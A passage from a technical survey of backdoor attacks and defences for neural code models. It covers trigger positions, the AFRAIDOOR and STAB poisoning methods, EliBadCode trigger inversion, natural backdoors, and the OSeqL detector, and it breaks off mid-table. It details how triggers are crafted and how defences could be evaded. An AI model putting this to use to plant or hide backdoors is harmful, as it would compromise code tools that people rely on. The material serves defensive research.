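| Multiply by 2 | 81.7% |
| Multiply by 3 | 100% |

The first three figures match how often that label is correct anyway, so the backdoor was not activated. Stretching the distances between tokens activated it, and the results fit the 90-token threshold well. Multiplying the distances by 3 makes a 30-token article span 87 positions, close to the 89 that a normal 90-token article spans. Multiplying by 2 brings only articles of 46 tokens or more up to that span, and the success rate was in between. Lengths near the threshold also activated the backdoor some of the time.

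Adding 50 padding tokens that the model's attention ignored did not change the rate, which was 26.7% for the same articles with and without padding. The backdoor therefore responded to the spacing of the tokens that the model attends to, not to the physical length of the input.

These results show that a backdoor can be sensitive to position, since a change in layout alone switched this one on. But a length trigger is different from a string that works only in one place. If a code model had a length-triggered backdoor, adding `int upperhexdigits;` at I1 or I5 of `countAbove` would lengthen the input equally, so either insertion could set it off. The details might also differ for CodeBERT, which has a learned vector for each position, so even a uniform shift would change its input representation.

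An attacker can combine a length condition with a conventional trigger, though this is difficult. Wen and colleagues wanted a backdoor that activated only when the input began with `cf` and was also long enough. They trained the model on all four combinations of the two conditions, using the malicious output only when both held. The model could still rely mainly on `cf` rather than the length, so they added more examples with lengths close to the threshold. This difficulty is relevant to the hypothesis about fixed placement.

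The models apparently learned a distinctive string more easily than a positional condition, even when the training data required both. If the trigger is always at the top of the poisoned code, the model doesn't need to learn position at all. An attacker who wanted a trigger that worked only at the top would probably need to use the same technique of including examples with the trigger elsewhere and the correct output.

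## One trigger and one adversarial name moved through the same function

In their work on removing backdoors, Sun and colleagues tested a backdoored defect detector on a defective function, moving a trigger and an adversarial perturbation through the function's identifiers. The trigger made the detector classify the function as non-defective at every position, while the perturbation worked only at some.

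Sun and colleagues concluded that triggers are more robust than perturbations. They tested a single function, to justify one step of EliBadCode, their backdoor removal method, but theirs seems to be the only published experiment that moves both a trigger and an adversarial name through the same code.

### The experiment

The trigger was `testo_init`, and the adversarial name was `evalCodeoOpenraught`. Sun and colleagues found the adversarial name with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that improves a string one token at a time. They ran the search at the first identifier in the function and aimed for the label "non-defective", which was also the backdoor's target. They then put each string at every identifier site in turn and recorded the detector's output. They kept the weights, the program and the two strings the same to isolate the effect of position.

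An attack counted as successful if the detector's probability for "defective" fell below 0.5. `testo_init` succeeded at every site, but `evalCodeoOpenraught` only at some, and Sun and colleagues name the 1st, 3rd and 8th.

The first identifier in a C function is normally the function's own name, which usually occurs once, while most variables occur at least twice. The perturbation therefore probably had more copies at the sites where it failed than at the site where the search took place, so a shortage of copies probably doesn't explain the failures.

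If the detector in this test was trained on the study's usual poisoned data, it had seen `testo_init` only as a function name during training, yet the trigger also worked as a variable name. This fits the argument from rarity, but one function is weak evidence.

### Masking sensitivity

Sun and colleagues also measured how much the detector relied on each name. They replaced one identifier at a time with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how the loss changed. The masking sensitivity of site $i$ is

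$$d_i = \left|\,L(f_\theta(s),\,y) - L(f_\theta(s_i^m),\,y)\,\right|$$

where $s$ is the original function, $s_i^m$ is the same function with identifier $i$ masked, and $y$ is the correct label. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

The following example uses four sites and invented probabilities. The original function is defective, and the detector gives that label a probability of 0.80, so the loss is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.22$. The last two columns show the probability of "defective" after each attack.

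| Site | Probability when masked | Loss when masked | Sensitivity | With perturbation | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The trigger succeeds at all four sites, but the perturbation succeeds only at sites 1 and 3. It fails at site 2, even though that site is the second most sensitive. Masking the name there makes the detector more certain that the function is defective, so removing it works against the attacker. The sensitivity formula doesn't show this because it takes the absolute value of the change. At site 3, masking the old name changes little because that name contributed little, but a new name can still mislead the detector.

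The real function shows a similar mismatch. Sun and colleagues name the 1st, 2nd and 8th sites as sensitive, whereas the perturbation succeeded at the 1st, 3rd and 8th. Both lists are examples and may be incomplete, so the perturbation could also have worked at the 2nd site. The match at the 1st site is weak evidence because the search tuned the perturbation there. The 8th is therefore the only site named as sensitive where a perturbation tuned elsewhere is reported to have succeeded. This function gives little support for relying on masking sensitivity to predict where a perturbation works, although it may well help.

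### Why a trigger should depend less on its site

Let $F$ be the model's score in favour of "non-defective", with the attack succeeding when $F$ is above zero. For a string $w$ at site $p$ of program $s$, the score splits into three parts:

$$F(s \oplus_p w) = a(s,p) + g(w) + h(w,s,p)$$

The first part, $a$, comes from the rest of the program. The second, $g$, is the string's average contribution across the places it appears. The third, $h$, depends on the particular combination of string, program and site. Any score can be split this way, so the formula requires no assumptions about the network. The two attacks are likely to increase different parts.

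With 2% of the data poisoned, `testo_init` appears in several hundred otherwise dissimilar functions, all labeled "non-defective". The detector can classify them all correctly by learning a large value of $g$ for that string. Learning a separate $h$ for each function would be harder and would not help with new functions.

A perturbation search succeeds if $g+h$ is large enough at one site in one program, regardless of how much each term contributes. Suppose that $a$ is −2. A name with $g=1$ and $h=2$ scores 1 and succeeds, while a name with $g=1.5$ and $h=0$ scores −0.5 and fails. The search keeps the first name, although the second would do better at a site where both have an $h$ of zero. Because the search picks the best of many candidates, it tends to select a name with an unusually high $h$, and most of that advantage disappears when the name moves.

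Two studies of backdoors fit this account of poisoning. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) reports that, at a constant poisoning rate, a trigger works less well the more often its pattern occurs in clean data, where ordinary labels lower $g$. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* finds that, at equal poisoning rates, fixed triggers usually work better than grammatical ones, which work better than the even more varied triggers written by a language model. For perturbations, the best support is still Yefet and colleagues' finding that their edits generally failed in other programs.

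### Perturbations optimized over many programs

The comparison was uneven. Training had fitted the detector to `testo_init` in hundreds of programs, whereas the search had fitted `evalCodeoOpenraught` to one site in one program. A fairer rival would be a name $w$ that minimizes the loss over a set of programs $S$ and over all the sites $P(s)$ in each of them:

$$\min_w \sum_{s\in S}\,\sum_{p\in P(s)} L\big(f_\theta(s\oplus_p w),\,y^*\big)$$

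A search over many programs favours a large $g$, since a favourable $h$ in one program has little effect on the result. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) introduced this kind of search for ordinary text, optimizing one string for all the inputs in a dataset. Despite the title, such strings are perturbations in the sense used here, because the attacker searches for them using a model that is already trained.

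In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020) presented an early attack on code models that used no search. They attacked code2seq, which represents a name as the sum of the vectors of up to five words in it. Some words have much longer vectors than others, typically words that are frequent in the training data but not extremely frequent. Writing such a word five times in a row produces a name whose vector is five times as long as the word's. They gave this name to a randomly chosen local variable and counted a success if the word then appeared in the predicted method name.

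This worked in 37.1% to 58.7% of cases, depending on the training data, compared with 1.4% to 3.9% for words drawn from the whole vocabulary. Neither the program nor the site influenced the choice of word. A perturbation can evidently have a large $g$ without poisoning, at least for a model that adds up word vectors. But the definition of success is lenient, since the rest of the predicted name could be anything.

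Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, come closer to a fair comparison. They used GCG to optimize one string over ten vulnerable C and C++ functions, then tested it unchanged on 5,000. An attack succeeded if a detector that had correctly flagged a function then classified it as benign. The table gives success rates in percent when the string replaced the name of one identifier. For the first column, they optimized the string on a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

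| Detector | String from another model | String from the detector itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.94 | 92.60 |
| CodeAstra | 4.72 | 85.41 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 34.66 | 43.49 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.31 | 16.27 |

On two of the four detectors, a single adversarial name worked in most programs, even though the models had not been trained to respond to it. Random names worked 7% to 30% of the time. The highest success rate, on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, should be read with care because that model had flagged only 22% of the vulnerable functions before the attack, so it already leaned towards "benign". CodeAstra had flagged 69%. When the researchers repeated the search with different sets of ten functions, the success rate on CodeAstra averaged 80.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

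These names transferred between programs, but the attack chose where to put them. It renamed the identifier that the detector had flagged as the source of the flaw or, failing that, the most frequent local name. Both rules pick sites where a new name is likely to matter. Placement also mattered for other edits. Sun, Oprea and Wong found that a comment worked better at the end of the code than at the start on Llama3.1-8B and CodeAstra, and that a string had a much larger effect as the name of an unused macro than inside the macro's body. A perturbation that works across programs may therefore still be sensitive to position.

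Two other attacks reuse material across programs. Jenko and colleagues optimized a comment on a handful of completion tasks for each type of vulnerability, then inserted it in the same place in every request, which raised the share of insecure completions by around 50 percentage points. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) describes an attack that mines many programs for syntax-tree patterns that strongly influence the target model. Its average success rate was 33% higher, in relative terms, than that of ALERT, which fits its names to each program separately.

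None of these experiments includes a backdoored model, so they do not show how a widely optimized perturbation would compare with a trigger. Running such a search on the backdoored detector could find the trigger, since that may be the string that works best across all programs and sites. A cleaner design would train two detectors on the same data, one with poisoned examples and one without. The researcher would optimize a name over many functions and sites on the clean detector, then move it through new functions on that detector. The trigger would be moved through the same new functions on the poisoned detector.

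Each function would also need a run with no edit as a control. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, runs every task 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it. The trigger is a filename in some tasks and file content in others.

### Triggers that are also perturbations

Some attackers combine the two methods. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes AFRAIDOOR, a backdoor that generates its triggers by adversarial search to avoid a single repeated string that a defender could spot.

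The attacker trains a small "crafting model" on clean data. For each program to be poisoned, the attack replaces every variable with an unknown token and computes the gradient of the loss for the target output. It averages each variable's gradient over all its occurrences, because they must all receive the same name, and picks the token that should reduce the loss most. If that token is not a valid name or is already in use, the attack takes the next best. It repeats this for every variable, then changes the program's label to the target. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker runs the same procedure on a new program.

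With 5% of the training data poisoned, AFRAIDOOR made CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 produce the target output in 93.78% to 98.53% of attacks. A fixed piece of dead code did so every time. The programs on which AFRAIDOOR failed averaged 50 tokens, compared with 77 for those on which it succeeded. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of identifiers, which leaves too little room for the adversarial names. The number of available sites therefore seems to affect this backdoor, though one would not expect it to affect `testo_init`.

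The attacker finds AFRAIDOOR's names in the same way as adversarial perturbations, but they probably work on the victim because of the poisoning. The crafting model is a two-layer LSTM, quite unlike the three victims, and in code summarization the target is one particular sentence about loading training data from a disk. Names fitted to an LSTM would be very unlikely to make an unpoisoned CodeBERT output that sentence 98% of the time. However, the success rates all come from poisoned models, so they do not show how much the names achieve on their own. Testing the names on clean versions of the victims would answer that question.

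The same string could therefore be a trigger or a perturbation, depending on what the model has learned. A model poisoned with `testo_init` can learn that string, but AFRAIDOOR's poisoned programs don't all share one string, so the model has to learn something the names have in common, such as their association with the target output.

A common feature of this kind can depend on the data behind it, as Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, found when the attacker and the victim used different datasets. They suspected that AFRAIDOOR's search exploits sharp minima, regions where a small change in the crafting model's weights greatly changes its loss. Names found there might reflect quirks of one dataset. Their own attack, STAB, trains the crafting model to have a low loss even at the worst nearby weights:

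$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\delta)$$

Each training step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. STAB also chooses all the new names in a program together, whereas AFRAIDOOR chooses them one variable at a time. STAB's loss has extra terms that favor giving every occurrence of a variable the same name and different variables different names.

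Chang and colleagues tested both attacks on PLBART and CodeT5 with three Python datasets, using each dataset in turn for the crafting model and for the victim. The success rates below, in percent, are averages of their results over both models and both tasks, method naming and summarization.

| Attack | Same dataset | Different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR | 85.2 | 77.5 |
| STAB | 85.9 | 85.0 |

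AFRAIDOOR loses almost eight points when the datasets differ, while STAB loses about one. The paper's abstract reports a 12.4% advantage for STAB across datasets, more than the 7.5 points in this table. Training STAB's crafting model in the ordinary way lowered the success rate against PLBART by 1.6 to 5.5 points, so the flatter loss explains part of the improvement. The joint choice of names probably explains some of the rest.

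The attack weakened when $\rho$ was too large. Chang and colleagues suggest that the triggers then vary too much for the victim model to easily learn a consistent association. This agrees with the account of poisoning above, since even a backdoor without a fixed string needs its poisoned examples to have enough in common.

STAB's results concern a change of dataset, and its flatness is a property of the crafting model's weights, so neither shows whether its names would still work in other positions. Both attacks rename every variable they can, which leaves no single string to move, but a researcher could shuffle the finished names among the variables of the same function. If the backdoor still activated, the victim model would be responding to the names as a set, much as the detector responded to `testo_init`. If it often failed, which variable received each name would matter too, and position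 would affect these triggers as it affects ordinary perturbations.

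## Removing a backdoor by searching at insensitive positions: EliBadCode

EliBadCode, a backdoor removal method by Sun and colleagues, searches a trained model for the unknown trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it. It tries candidate triggers at the identifiers the model relies on least, because a string that changes the output there is more likely to be the trigger than an ordinary perturbation. The full method removed most of the effect of simple triggers, but the choice of position mainly made the search faster.

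The defender in this setting has downloaded a model or paid someone else to train it. They have some clean examples and can read the model's weights, but they don't know whether it has a backdoor or what the trigger and target label would be.

### Narrowing the search

Trigger inversion means searching a suspect model for a string that acts like its hidden trigger. For each possible label $y'$, the search looks for the string $t$ that minimizes

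$$\mathcal{L}_{inv}(t, y') = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim X'}\,L\big(f_{\theta}(s\oplus t),\,y'\big)$$

where $X'$ is a small set of clean functions. In a backdoored model, this loss should fall much lower for the attacker's target label than for any other.

CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, which gives about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token strings. EliBadCode first discards every token that could not be part of an identifier. In Java, an identifier may contain only letters, digits, underscores and dollar signs, and may not start with a digit. The filter does not enforce conventions such as camel case, since an attacker can break them. For Java, it leaves 15,838 tokens, which makes the number of five-token strings about 320 times smaller.

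### Why sensitive sites mislead the search

EliBadCode then picks the identifier with the lowest masking sensitivity in each clean function. If a defect detector relied heavily on `limit` in `countAbove` and hardly at all on `v`, the search would put its candidate strings at R5. In another function, the chosen site might be a parameter or the function's name.

EliBadCode avoids sensitive sites because the inversion loss is not specific to backdoors. A search for an adversarial perturbation that works on many programs minimizes the same loss, so trigger inversion can find either kind of string. In terms of the earlier split of the score, it may return a string whose effect depends on its site (a large $h$) instead of the trigger, which works at any site (a large $g$). Where the model relies heavily on a name, many replacements can lower the loss a little, and the search may keep refining one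 of them. At a site with little influence, ordinary names barely change the score, so the trigger's tokens should stand out.

Masking sensitivity is an imperfect guide to where a perturbation works, which weakens this argument. The search also has some protection against strings that suit only one function, even without the step that selects positions. It optimizes one string over 30 functions per label, so such strings score badly.

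### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

EliBadCode improves the string with GCG, the search that also produced `evalCodeoOpenraught`. Researchers originally used GCG to find suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. EliBadCode starts with five random tokens from the filtered vocabulary, a length that covers more than 90% of identifiers, and repeats these steps up to 100 times:

1. Insert the string at the chosen site in every clean function and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the string's one-hot vectors, as DAMP does.
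2. For each of the five tokens, list the 64 replacements that should lower the loss most according to the gradient.
3. Make 64 copies of the string. In each copy, replace one randomly chosen token with a random entry from its list.
4. Run the model on all the copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The last step is needed because, as with DAMP, the replacements ranked highest by the gradient often fail. The search tests at most 64 of the 320 possible replacements in each round, so over 100 rounds it tries at most 6,400 of about $10^{21}$ strings. As printed, the algorithm keeps the best copy even if it is worse than the current string. This can help the search leave a dead end, but it can also lose a good string.

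In code search, the defender must also find the query word the attacker chose, so EliBadCode optimizes that word together with the trigger.

### From a string to a repaired model

The search runs once for each label and returns a string and a final loss. An outlier test is then used to find a label with an unusually low loss. Sun and colleagues took this test from Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers. It measures how far each loss lies from the median, relative to the typical distance. With only two labels, as in defect and clone detection, both losses are equally far from the median, so this test alone can't separate them. Another criterion would be needed, such as a fixed threshold on the loss. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, use such a threshold in DBS, an inversion method for text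 models.

The string may also contain tokens that have no effect. In an example from the first version of the EliBadCode paper, *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (2024), the search returned `Test`, `o`, `Info`, `Create` and `Float`. EliBadCode removes one token at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15, which left `Test` and `o`. Joined, they make `Testo`, which is six single-character edits from the actual trigger, `testo_init`. Sun and colleagues report the same distance for the trigger they recovered from the CodeBERT defect detector, and a fragment with the wrong capital letter was evidently enough.

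Finally, EliBadCode fine-tunes the model to break the link between the recovered trigger $\hat{t}$ and the target label $\hat{y}$:

$$\min_{\theta_l}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\Big[L\big(f(s;\theta_l),\,y\big) - L\big(f(s\oplus\hat{t};\theta_l),\,\hat{y}\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary code, and the second pushes it away from the target label when the trigger is present. EliBadCode updates only the last layer's weights, $\theta_l$, because updating the whole model on so little data lowered its accuracy. The earlier layers may therefore still encode the trigger, even if the last layer no longer responds to it.

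The formula differs from the experimental settings in the first version of the paper, where functions with the inserted trigger keep their correct labels. The difference matters for non-defective functions. Correct labels would train the detector to keep classifying them as non-defective, whereas the formula pushes the detector towards "defective" whenever the trigger is present.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes an objective that should avoid this overcorrection. It trains the model to give the same prediction and produce similar internal vectors with and without the trigger. It also draws triggers from a distribution instead of using a single string.

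### How much of the backdoor remained

Sun and colleagues tested all 27 combinations of three attacks (CodePoisoner, BadCode and AFRAIDOOR), three tasks (defect detection, clone detection and code search) and three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder). CodePoisoner's trigger was `testo_init`, and BadCode's was the suffix `rb`. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three models. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same amount of clean data but no recovered trigger.

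| Attack and task | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | DBS | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner, defects | 99.04 | 94.63 | 98.82 | 0.93 |
| CodePoisoner, clones | 100 | 96.97 | 100 | 4.73 |
| BadCode, defects | 99.76 | 96.84 | 46.38 | 2.64 |
| BadCode, clones | 100 | 97.13 | 63.68 | 6.11 |

Further training on clean code hardly weakened the backdoors, so the recovered trigger accounts for nearly all of the improvement. No defect detector lost more than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary code.

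Some attack success rates (ASR) after removal are surprisingly low, such as 0.24% for CodePoisoner on CodeBERT. Read literally, the ASR formula includes defective functions that the detector misses even without a trigger, and a detector with an accuracy of about 63% probably misses far more than 0.24% of defective functions. Perhaps the count left out the functions that the detector already missed. Alternatively, unlearning may have overcorrected, so that the detector now treats the trigger as a sign of a defect, which the unlearning formula would encourage. Adding the trigger to non-defective functions and counting the false alarms would settle the question.

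AFRAIDOOR was harder to remove. Its success rate after EliBadCode was 9.71% to 10.58% on defect detection and 14.08% to 16.20% on clone detection, depending on the model. This is probably because AFRAIDOOR uses many names instead of a single string, so the search can find only what those names have in common. Chang and colleagues list EliBadCode among the defences that STAB, their successor to AFRAIDOOR, should withstand.

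The results for code search were also weaker. CodePoisoner's trigger lifted snippets from an ANR of about 50% to 9.55% on average. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them back to 15.51%, and EliBadCode to 24.95%. After EliBadCode, the trigger still kept more than half of its effect on the ranking, although the snippets no longer reached the top ten of 100 results. BadCode's figures are nearly the same.

Sun and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training models on triggers longer than the five tokens it searches for. The table shows the results on CodeBERT after removal.

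| Trigger | Tokens | Defects, ASR (%) | Clones, ASR (%) | Code search, ANR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `testo_initRet` | 5 | 0.24 | 6.34 | 25.52 |
| `testo_init_retVal` | 7 | 2.07 | 7.57 | 24.35 |
| `testo_init_retVal_getFrame` | 10 | 4.84 | 9.16 | 22.47 |

The defence weakened slowly as the trigger got longer, because recovering part of a long trigger was usually enough to unlearn it. But all three trigger strings start with `testo_init`, so a long trigger that worked only when complete would be a harder test.

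The largest model in the study was a version of StarCoder with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. EliBadCode reduced CodePoisoner's success rate on it to 2.87% for defect detection and 5.17% for clone detection. Combining the recovered triggers with ONION or AttDef, two defences that delete suspicious tokens from the input, reduced the success rate to zero without unlearning.

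### The comparison with DBS

DBS uses a different kind of search. Instead of testing real strings, Shen and colleagues represent each trigger token as a blend of every token in the vocabulary. The weight of token $j$ in the $i$-th place is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{m}\exp(w_{im}/\lambda)}$$

where the search adjusts the values $w_{ij}$. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how mixed the blend is. At a high temperature many tokens contribute and the loss changes smoothly, which makes the search easier, but the result may not correspond to any real token. At a low temperature one token dominates, but the loss becomes so jagged that the search easily gets stuck.

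DBS therefore lowers the temperature gradually, halving $\lambda$ whenever the loss is small enough. Otherwise it multiplies $\lambda$ by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise. A real trigger must produce a very small loss, so a larger loss means the search has reached a wrong string. On 60 backdoored text models covering three tasks, DBS cut average attack success rates from 96–100% to 3–9%.

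DBS did almost nothing against `testo_init` on code models, and it removed about half of the effect of `rb`. Sun and colleagues suggest that a single-token trigger is easier to recover. They kept the original settings of DBS, which might have done better with settings tuned for code. They also tried giving it the filtered vocabulary, but they believe this created more dead ends. They could not use DBS for code search because it has to try every target label, and there are too many possible query words.

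Position doesn't explain why EliBadCode did so much better, since it also worked without choosing insensitive sites.

### What choosing the position adds

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of position by running the search on a backdoored CodeBERT defect detector at sites of different sensitivity. At the least sensitive site in each function, the search found an effective trigger after 25 epochs (rounds of the search). It took longer at more sensitive sites, and at some it had found no effective trigger after 100 epochs.

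They then removed one step at a time from the complete method, using the same task and model, with CodePoisoner as the attack. The last column shows how many single-character edits separate the recovered trigger from `testo_init`.

| Version | Epochs to find the trigger | ASR after removal (%) | Accuracy (%) | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25 | 0.24 | 62.57 | 6 |
| No choice of position | 52 | 0.24 | 62.57 | 6 |
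| No removal of useless tokens | 25 | 0.08 | 60.98 | 15 |
| No vocabulary filter | Not found | 100 | 63.73 | 9 |

Choosing the position halved the number of epochs, but the repaired model was no better. The success rate, accuracy and distance from the real trigger are identical in the first two rows, so both searches probably found the same string. By contrast, the backdoor remained intact without the vocabulary filter. Keeping the useless tokens lowered accuracy by 1.6 points overall, and to 54.92% on functions that contained those tokens.

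The search failed at some sensitive sites but succeeded when EliBadCode made no effort to avoid them. This is because most functions in the data contain only a few identifiers, so a search that ignores sensitivity will often use an insensitive site by chance, while a search that uses a sensitive site in every function never will.

A slower search can also fail, because the search stops after 100 epochs. With CodeT5, 50 epochs were too few in some scenarios even with the position step. If leaving out that step doubled the search time in those scenarios too, the search could need more than 100 epochs and miss the trigger. The ablation doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one model, one task and one attack.

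The epoch counts also don't establish why the search is slower at sensitive sites. If ordinary perturbations are the cause, the strings from failed searches should work where the search found them but often fail elsewhere. Inserting those strings into new functions would test this.

An attacker could also exploit EliBadCode's choice of search positions. The method assumes that the trigger works at insensitive positions, which is true of a trigger that works everywhere. Shen and colleagues tested DBS on text models, some of which had "local" triggers that work only in a certain range of positions, such as the first half of a sentence. A backdoor in a code model might similarly respond to `testo_init` only as a function name. The function name was a sensitive position in the function that Sun and colleagues examined, so a search at insensitive positions could easily miss such a trigger.

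### Trigger-like strings in clean models

A detector also has to recognize models that have no backdoor. Sun and colleagues ran EliBadCode on 24 models, 18 backdoored and 6 clean, and report no false positives, while DBS had a false positive rate of 50%. Six clean models are a small sample, so even a detector that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of getting all six right.

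Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, then used EliBadCode to look for trigger-like strings in models that nobody had poisoned. They call such strings natural backdoors. They tested 44 scenarios combining five models, four tasks and twelve targets, and concluded that natural backdoors are widespread. The table shows the results for the two tasks with the strongest effects. In this study, ASR counts only predictions that the string changed.

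| Target | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective code passes as non-defective, ASR (%) | 57.18 | 9.94 | 73.82 |
| Non-defective code gets flagged, ASR (%) | 18.12 | 2.84 | 62.30 |
| Code search for "file", ANR (%) | 23.59 | 24.56 | 26.45 |
| Code search for "data", ANR (%) | 30.86 | 31.56 | 26.59 |

In one example, renaming `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT classify a defective function as non-defective. In another, renaming `path` to `filename` raised a snippet with a hardcoded secret from sixth to second place in the search results for "Read credentials from file". Strings for code summarization and code repair were much weaker. Most worked less than 10% of the time and some only about 1%, so not all 44 scenarios amount to a serious vulnerability.

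These findings are consistent with the report of no false positives. A natural trigger that works 57% of the time leaves a higher loss than an injected one that works nearly always, so a well-placed threshold could separate the two. But the gap is narrower for a model like UniXcoder, and the loss for a backdoor that an attacker had deliberately weakened could fall within it.

The strings are more of a problem for the idea behind the position step. Chen and colleagues left out EliBadCode's removal of useless tokens and its unlearning, but apparently kept its choice of insensitive sites. The models contained no planted trigger, but the search found strings that changed most of UniXcoder's predictions. Searching at insensitive sites may make finding ordinary perturbations less likely, but it doesn't prevent it.

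By the definitions used here, these strings are adversarial perturbations rather than backdoors, because nobody poisoned the training data. Chen and colleagues argue that they differ from ordinary perturbations because they come from accidental associations in the training data. For instance, the token `filename` is unusually common in code that matches the word "file". Removing it from the string `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` weakened the attack, raising the ANR from 30.99% to 40.86%, while removing other tokens generally had little effect. However, the most strongly associated tokens did only slightly better on their own than random ones, so the association explains only part of the effect.

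Natural and injected triggers also affect the model's internal vectors differently. In CodeBERT's last layer, an injected trigger moved the vectors by an average distance of 7.82, compared with 2.82 for a natural one. Most of the injected trigger's effect appeared abruptly at the eighth of the twelve layers. Programs with natural triggers stayed mixed with ordinary programs, which would make them harder to spot by looking for a separate cluster.

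### ScanNBT

EliBadCode tends to return variations on one string, so a defender who trains the model to unlearn that string may leave other strings that still trigger the backdoor. Chen and colleagues designed ScanNBT to find a wider range. It runs the same kind of search but tracks the attack success rate. If the rate hasn't improved for ten rounds, ScanNBT records the best string so far, bans its tokens and starts again from a new random string. Repeating this produces a set of strings that share no tokens.

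ScanNBT does not appear to choose positions. Its published algorithm takes ordinary clean functions and lists no step for selecting a position, although the inversion step it repeats could include one. EliBadCode's published algorithm, by contrast, takes functions in which EliBadCode has already masked the least sensitive identifier.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on clean CodeBERT models. For the target "non-defective", the strings had an average success rate of 32.46% with EliBadCode and 35.88% with ScanNBT, and both methods took about 15 minutes. The share of distinct tokens among the strings rose from 0.21 with EliBadCode to 0.93 with ScanNBT, largely because of the ban on reusing tokens. The later strings still worked, which is more informative because it means that the model responds to many unrelated names.

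Unlearning was effective against the strings that the search had found. In code search, it returned the average ANR to 48.7%, close to the starting value of about 50%, whereas EliBadCode had returned it to only about 25% for injected triggers. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues tested the same strings they had unlearned. With an injected backdoor, the defender unlearns an approximation such as `Testo`, but the attacker uses `testo_init`.

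*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a related problem in image classifiers. Unlearning triggers found by a search often failed, and three attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time on a standard image dataset. EliBadCode did much better against the attackers' real triggers, but it would still be useful to search the repaired model again for strings that activate the backdoor.

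### Models and triggers outside its reach

EliBadCode needs the model's weights, so it can't inspect a model available only through a remote service. Sun and colleagues suggest training a local copy on the service's outputs and searching the copy instead. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and a 350-million-parameter copy. Of the three natural triggers that worked on the copy, one also worked on GPT-3.5, with a success rate of 12%. The copy might not learn an injected trigger if none of the queries used to train it contained the trigger.

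The method also needs clean code. The search failed with fewer than 20 examples and worked best with 30, the most the researchers' server could handle. Unlearning used 10% of the training data, or about 2,200 functions for defect detection and 25,000 for code search. A defender who has only downloaded a model may not have that much trustworthy labelled data.

EliBadCode was also built to recover only triggers made of identifier tokens. Sun and colleagues left out dead-code triggers because people and static analysis tools can spot them more easily. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* uses triggers that add no new name or statement. They are coding styles that are rare in a given language, chosen by measuring how often each style occurs in a large collection of code. Chen and colleagues explain that gradient-based searches can't reliably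 recover such triggers, because changes to a program's structure must still produce valid code and can't be adjusted by small amounts. They suggest searching graph representations of programs instead.

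## Finding a trigger by removing one piece of the input at a time

EliBadCode repairs a model, which requires access to its weights. Someone who can only run a suspect model can instead check each program for a trigger before trusting the model's verdict. If an inserted line is the only reason a defective function passes as clean, deleting that line should restore the correct verdict. The defender doesn't know which line it is, so they test the program with each line deleted in turn.

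*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) introduces OSeqL, a detector based on this idea. OSeqL found nearly every one-line trigger that had fooled the model but also raised many false alarms.

### How OSeqL scans a function

OSeqL runs the model once on the whole input and once on each version with one line missing. It then looks for outliers among the resulting scores. One of its three outlier tests uses the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of the scores and flags line $i$ if its score $p_i$ lies outside

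$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\,\big]$$

OSeqL discards any outlier whose removal leaves the predicted label unchanged. It then reports whichever remaining line changed the score most when removed. If no outliers remain, it reports that the input has no trigger.

Suppose that a poisoned detector would normally call `countAbove` defective because nothing checks whether `values` is null. The attacker adds `int capacity = 5333;`, a trigger from the OSeqL experiments, at I5, and the probability of "defective" falls to 0.04. The scan might then give these results, with invented probabilities:

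| Line removed | Probability of "defective" |
|---|---|
| `int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {` | 0.10 |
| `int total = 0;` | 0.06 |
| `for (int v : values) {` | 0.12 |
| `if (v > limit) {` | 0.08 |
| `total = total + 1;` | 0.05 |
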